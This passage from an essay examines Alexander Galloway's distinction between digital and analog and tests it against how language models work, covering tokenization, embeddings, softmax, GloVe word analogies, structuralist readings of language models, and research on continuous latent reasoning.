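For phenomenologists, philosophers who study first-person experience, intent means that thinking is always directed at something, as a person faces an object. Galloway adds the theorist Sara Ahmed's criticism that facing one thing pushes others into the background, which can turn a way of perceiving into a way of ranking people. He also cites Edmund Husserl, who in 1891 grounded number in psychology rather than logic. Galloway regards this as a blow to the idea that thinking is computation, but it is a weak objection, because even if people got the idea of number from experience, that wouldn't limit what a machine can do with numbers.

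Galloway takes the remaining sense from Deleuze, for whom intent becomes intensity, the temporary strengthening of a quality or feeling. He compares intensity loosely to the velocity of an affect, or better, its acceleration. The comparison comes from calculus, and a network computes rates of change at every training step. But Deleuze's intensity belongs to the feeling itself, and a program can calculate how fast a feeling grows without having it.

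Galloway claims that digital media can really handle only features. When they seem to handle directedness or intensity, he thinks they are simulating it, as a machine does in the Turing test when it tries to pass for a person in conversation. He admits that he makes this claim intuitively, even dogmatically, but believes he could support it.

Galloway's history of AI centers on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on phenomenology in the 1960s and 1970s to argue that computers could not think by following explicit rules. Galloway believes that Dreyfus won, and that AI recovered because researchers gave up their old assumptions and rebuilt the field on empiricism, the doctrine that knowledge comes from experience. The neuron is an example of this approach, since training examples adjust its weights and nobody writes a rule for them. But this history is too simple, because Frank Rosenblatt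 was already training a simple neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s, and later networks also needed far more data and faster computers. Galloway doesn't think empiricism solved everything. In *Big Bro*, a review of Wendy Hui Kyong Chun's book *Discriminating Data*, he writes that data science inherits an old anxiety of skeptical empiricists, who want to make general claims but can't find a basis for generality. Neural networks face the same problem, because a network that fits its training examples may still be wrong about a new one.

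Galloway nevertheless classes all this as immature, or "larval," structuralism. In his view, data scientists register the world through differences, as Lévi-Strauss did, but haven't yet understood the symbolic order beneath their measurements. This is hard to reconcile with the contrast he draws between structuralism and empiricism in *The Paucity of Digital Theory*. A measurement of 0.5 is also a matter of degree, unlike a two-sided opposition such as fresh and rotten. The computer stores 0.5 in binary digits, but these only encode the number and are unrelated to what it measures. The comparison with structuralism therefore suits a network's encoding better than its features. It may be stronger for language. Introducing an interview with Galloway's co-author Leif Weatherby, Manley summarizes Weatherby's view that large language models separate language from cognition in a way that earlier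 structuralist theories had described.

### Performance and simulation

Suppose someone asks a 2026 model to repair a faulty program. The model reads the error message, tries a fix, abandons it when a test fails, finds the cause in another file and explains what it was trying to do. Its steps stay directed at one fault even as its description of the fault keeps changing. This looks like directedness, at least in a practical sense, but Galloway can call it simulation. He can say the same of any other performance, because a good simulation would also perform well. On this reading, nothing a model does could refute him, but his claim also doesn't predict what models will be able to do.

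Yet Galloway calls digital technology incompetent at directedness and intensity, and competence is judged by performance. The repaired program counts against him if he means ability, but not if he means lived experience, in which case he needs an argument about what experience requires. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. A simulated addition, however, is a real addition. The dispute is about whether simulated directedness is real directedness. Phenomenologists have reason to say it isn't, because for them directedness is a feature of experience, while anyone who defines it by what a system can do will say it is.

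Analog chips raise some doubt about the word "digital" in Galloway's claim. If discrete numbers were the obstacle, a network should come closer to real intent when its weights are stored as conductances. Narayanan and colleagues moved a network onto such a chip, and it did the same task slightly less well. Galloway could reply that the chip still takes in and gives out discrete numbers, but replacing those with continuous signals would hardly give an image classifier a point of view. Having a body and a situation of its own, which Dreyfus considered essential, seems more relevant than continuity.

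Galloway's 2025 chapter suggests a weaker and more plausible claim. It discusses the "hard question" of how data produces meaning. Galloway describes Silicon Valley's answer as calculating averages at great scale, and contrasts it with an answer he draws from Marx, that digital data produces meaning only in a circuit with something nondigital. A model in use belongs to such a circuit, because people wrote the text it trained on and people act on its answers. The repaired program can therefore mean something to the person who asked for it, whether or not the model experiences anything.

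## A language model: discrete tokens, continuous vectors

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its inputs and outputs are symbols from a fixed list, while the steps in between use smooth functions like those of the single neuron. Galloway's terms "digital" and "analog" therefore both seem to apply, and theorists disagree about which fits better.

### One prediction

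*Computation and its Connotations*, an essay on language models, gives the example of "Beware of the," which usually continues with "dog" or perhaps "step." Before a model can predict the next word, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a list of tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257 tokens. The numbers are only names, since token 4,000 isn't twice token 2,000 in any sense. Galloway's chapter in Fazi and colleagues treats naming and the digital as practically the same thing, so by that standard this step is fully digital.

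Someone has to decide how to divide text into tokens. In a 2022 conversation with Bode about computational literary studies, Galloway asked whether the token should be the letter, the word, the phrase, the sentence or the paragraph, and he doubted that even a plausible division would capture ambiguity and irony. Engineers usually use statistics to choose the tokens. Their program starts with a list of very small units, then repeatedly finds the neighboring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds it as a new token, until the list is full. Common words end up with their own token, while rare names need several.

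The model then looks up each token's embedding, a row of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. From here on, values vary by degrees, and a slight change in one slightly changes everything computed from it, though the number format limits how small a change can be. *Brain Numbers* (Berry, 2026) describes the coarse bfloat16 format as the default for most large-scale training.

"Bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank," but the layers of the network soon give it different vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to mix in information from the earlier tokens. A small network of neurons then processes each vector separately. After twelve such layers, the vector for "bank" depends heavily on whether "river" or "savings" came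 before it. The model can therefore handle a good deal of ambiguity after the text has lost its original form, which Galloway doesn't allow for when he worries about cutting. Bode raises a harder problem in her reply to him. She argued that ambiguity and irony don't exist in a text, because they need a situation in which someone produces the text and someone receives it. A model has only the parts of that situation that it can get from the surrounding words.

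The last vector gives every token on the list a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose the list had only three tokens, and the scores were 3 for "dog," 2 for "step" and 0 for "moon." The probabilities would be about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If the score of "step" rose to 2.1, its probability would rise smoothly to about 28%.

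The continuous part of the process ends when the program has to pick one token. It may draw at random according to the probabilities, or always take the most likely token, in which case a score of 3 beats 2.99 just as it would beat 0. If it picks "dog," the next prediction starts from "Beware of the dog," which doesn't include the 26% chance that "step" had. Galloway says that ranking is the only mechanism of judgment a digital system has. That is true of a program that always takes the most likely token, but a random draw also depends on how much more likely one token is than another.

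### Proportions between words

Galloway's proportion has a close relative in a test that researchers use on word vectors: man is to woman as king is to what?

Imagine embeddings with only two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for femaleness. Let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 2), king (5, 1) and queen (5, 2). Then

king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 2) = (5, 2) = queen

or, rearranged, king − man = queen − woman. This is a likeness between two differences, whereas Galloway's a/b = c/d is a likeness between two ratios. Logarithms connect them, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference: log(a/b) = log a − log b.

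GloVe, a method that Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, makes this connection explicit. They counted how often words occurred near one another in a text of 6 billion tokens, and calculated how likely various words were to turn up near "ice" and near "steam":

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near "ice" | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
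| Probability near "steam" | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio, before rounding | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

The ratios are more informative than the probabilities. "Solid" is much more likely to appear near "ice" than near "steam," and the reverse is true for "gas." The ratio is close to 1 for "water," which is related to both, and for "fashion," which is related to neither.

GloVe gives each word one vector as a main word and another as a neighbor. It adjusts them until, for each pair of words,

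main vector · neighbor vector + two constants ≈ log(number of times they occur together)

Here the dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Each word also has one constant, which largely accounts for how common the word is. Subtracting the equation for "steam" and "solid" from the equation for "ice" and "solid" leaves the vector difference ice − steam on one side and the logarithm of a ratio on the other. Apart from the constants, the dot product of ice − steam with "solid" should be log 8.9, or about 2.2. With "gas" it should be about −2.5, and with "fashion" nearly zero.

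If king − man equals queen − woman, both differences have the same product with any neighboring word k. Apart from the constants again, this means that

P(k near king) / P(k near man) = P(k near queen) / P(k near woman)

That is Galloway's formula for the analog, although he does not apply it to word vectors. The same relation can arise in a language model's final step. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference between their scores, so "dog" is e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7, times as likely as "step." If the model's scoring vectors for these four words formed an exact parallelogram, the ratio of the probability of "king" to that of "man" would equal the ratio for "queen" and "woman," whatever the preceding text.

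A good model can't satisfy that condition. After "White is about to checkmate the," the first ratio should be far larger than the second, because only a king can be checkmated. The parallelogram can therefore only be approximate, and the standard analogy test hides the error. Suppose queen were at (5, 4) instead of (5, 2). The sum would still land on (5, 2), which is 1 unit from king and 2 units from queen, so the nearest word would be "king." But the test excludes the three input words as answers, so the answer is "queen." Real tests compare angles instead of distances, but the outcome here is the same. Tal Linzen pointed out in 2016 that without this rule the answer is usually one of the input words. He also found that a program could do well in some categories by ignoring the first two words and choosing the nearest neighbor of the third.

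The vectors wouldn't be analog even if the proportion were exact, because GloVe starts from whole-number counts and all four words are tokens of one symbolic type. For Galloway, a cornerstone of analog philosophy is also that no two things are strictly comparable. But a program can compute a similarity between the embeddings of any two tokens, including "apple" and "orange."

### Galloway's statements since 2023

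Galloway has said little about language models in particular. *Alexander Galloway with Andrew Woolbright* (2023), an interview for *The Brooklyn Rail*, treats AI mainly as a matter of economics and culture, and doesn't explain how a language model works. Galloway objects that companies trained their models on "stolen value," meaning the pictures, websites and emails that people had put online over twenty years, and relied on poorly paid moderators to clean it up. He thinks using ChatGPT might at best recover a little of that value. He hopes amateurs will make strange and good things with AI, but expects most of its output to be bland and easy to recognize.

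Galloway's lecture of June 30, 2026 came closer to the subject of language models. The announcement, the Weibel Institute for Digital Cultures' *Axioms of AI* (2026), lists meaning and continuity among the "hard problems" that seem to elude computation. According to the announcement, such problems are handled mostly with the integers, together with arithmetic, logic and matrix operations. The lecture's five axioms were the Turing test, the Eliza effect (people's tendency to credit simple programs with understanding), "float fusion," scale and arbitrage. The announcement doesn't define float fusion or mention language models. But a language model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so Galloway would probably classify it as digital.

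### Signs, logic gates or vectors

A network has no single correct description. In *Neural Networks*, Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) point out that one could represent the same network as a series of matrices, a set diagram or something like a decision tree with weighted branches. The rival accounts of language models differ partly because they describe different things.

Weatherby's *Language Machines* (2025) starts from the text and defends a structuralist view of language. *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) summarizes this view as treating language as a system of signs that largely refer to other signs. Each word gets its value from the whole system, and reference to things comes afterward. In his interview with Manley, Weatherby contrasts this with Noam Chomsky's view that language is really cognition and Emily Bender's view that its essence is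 what a speaker intends. He thinks both are defending whatever machines can't yet do, a habit he calls "remainder humanism."

GloVe largely supports Galloway. The method learns to associate "ice" with "solid" purely from the words that appear near them in text. Its coordinates also mean nothing by themselves. Rotating the four vectors in the royal example by a quarter turn moves man to (−1, 1), woman to (−2, 1), king to (−1, 5) and queen to (−2, 5). The axes no longer represent royalty and femaleness in the same way, yet king − man + woman still equals queen. The rotation preserves only the relations between the vectors, which is very close to Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a sign has no positive content of its own.

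Weatherby also tells Manley that language, unlike sound or moving images, has "no analog counterpart," because its symbols divide the continuous sound that carries them. A model that works on text doesn't have even that sound. Galloway takes a similar view, describing Saussure's sign, with its two terms of signifier and signified, as a "digital atom." However, the relations that a model learns are matters of degree. "Dog" can be slightly closer to "wolf" than to "fox," which a table of opposites like Lévi-Strauss's can't show. Weatherby's structuralism therefore needs discrete signs whose differences vary continuously.

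Weatherby is less convincing when he takes people's inability to tell a model's writing from a person's as evidence that models have captured language along its most essential axis. Jenna Russell and colleagues reported in 2025 that a majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing correctly sorted 299 of 300 articles. That result fits Galloway's prediction that AI writing would be easy to spot better, at least for experienced readers. Yet Weatherby doesn't need this argument, because text can be recognizably AI-written and still be language.

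Clemens Apprich argues in *Errant Intelligence* that machine learning is "still bound to its symbolic prehistory," because neural networks and language models run on logic gates and Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. He adds that even the comparison between brains and microprocessors began with an abstraction, the idea that neurons work like logic gates. He wants theorists to stop imagining these systems as biological, though he doesn't want a return to the older AI of handwritten rules.

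His account is right about ordinary computers and fits Galloway's criterion of symbolic type. But it proves less about language models than it seems to. Every program on an ordinary computer runs on logic gates, whether it writes sentences or simulates ocean waves, so the gates can't explain the difference between the two kinds of program. The gates aren't always necessary either, since IBM and Micron's analog flash chip does a network's multiplications without them.

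The best case for calling the models continuous rests on the computation between the input tokens and the output tokens. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed that neural networks compute at a "subsymbolic" level. A symbolic program's rules operate on units that carry meaning themselves, such as the word "dog," whereas a network's rules operate on single numbers, and meaning belongs to patterns across many of them. David M. Berry makes a similar point about current models in *Vector Theory* (2026), which describes a word as a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions rather than a symbol with a fixed meaning.

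In 2024, Anthropic researchers found evidence for this in Claude 3 Sonnet. A direction in the model's internal vectors became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and for pictures of it. When the researchers raised its strength to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. A concept that one can strengthen by degrees is hard to describe as a token. But the same experiment counts against Berry's further claim that the weights are hard to read because "there is nothing to read." He also understates the role of symbols, because every token still has exactly one row in the embedding table.

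### Reasoning without written words

If the computation that matters happens in the vectors, a model might reason better without turning each intermediate step into words. Shibo Hao and colleagues tested this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, presented in 2025. A model normally reasons by writing out its steps, one token at a time. Their method, Coconut, feeds the model's final vector, a "continuous thought," straight back in as the next input without choosing a token.

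The researchers trained GPT-2 in stages, first on problems with written solutions, then with more and more of the written steps replaced by continuous thoughts. They tested it on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they designed. Each puzzle lists many statements of the form "every A is a B," with invented words, and asks which of two categories something belongs to. The solver has to find the one chain of statements that leads to an answer. To find out what the vectors contributed, the researchers also ran two variants of the staged training, one with a filler token in place of each continuous thought and one with nothing in its place.

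| Method | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, ordinary training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training, filler tokens | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Staged training, no replacement | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts beat written steps by almost 20 points and used about 14 tokens or vectors per problem instead of 49. But the last two rows show that staged training produced nearly all of that gain without any continuous thoughts. The mathematics problems give clearer evidence that the vectors matter, because continuous thoughts scored 10 points higher than filler tokens, though written steps still did best. This may be because writing "12" fixes an intermediate result exactly, much as a digital circuit restores a weakened signal, whereas an error in a vector can carry over into the next step. GPT-2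 is also tiny by 2026 standards, and larger models may behave differently.

Hao and colleagues found signs that a continuous thought can keep several possible next steps open at once, while a written token commits the model to one. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical basis in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), proving that a two-layer model with continuous thoughts can determine whether one point in a network of one-way links is reachable from another. Each continuous thought is a vector that combines all the points reached so far. The model can do this in a number of steps equal to the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its points. The best known result for comparable models that write tokens requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points.

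These results count against describing a language model only in terms of tokens, because a model can do part of its reasoning without choosing any. They are weaker evidence that continuity itself helps. The advantage may come from passing on more information at each step. Choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens passes on less than 16 bits, whereas a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 12,288 bits. A long enough string of discrete symbols could carry as much information as the vector.
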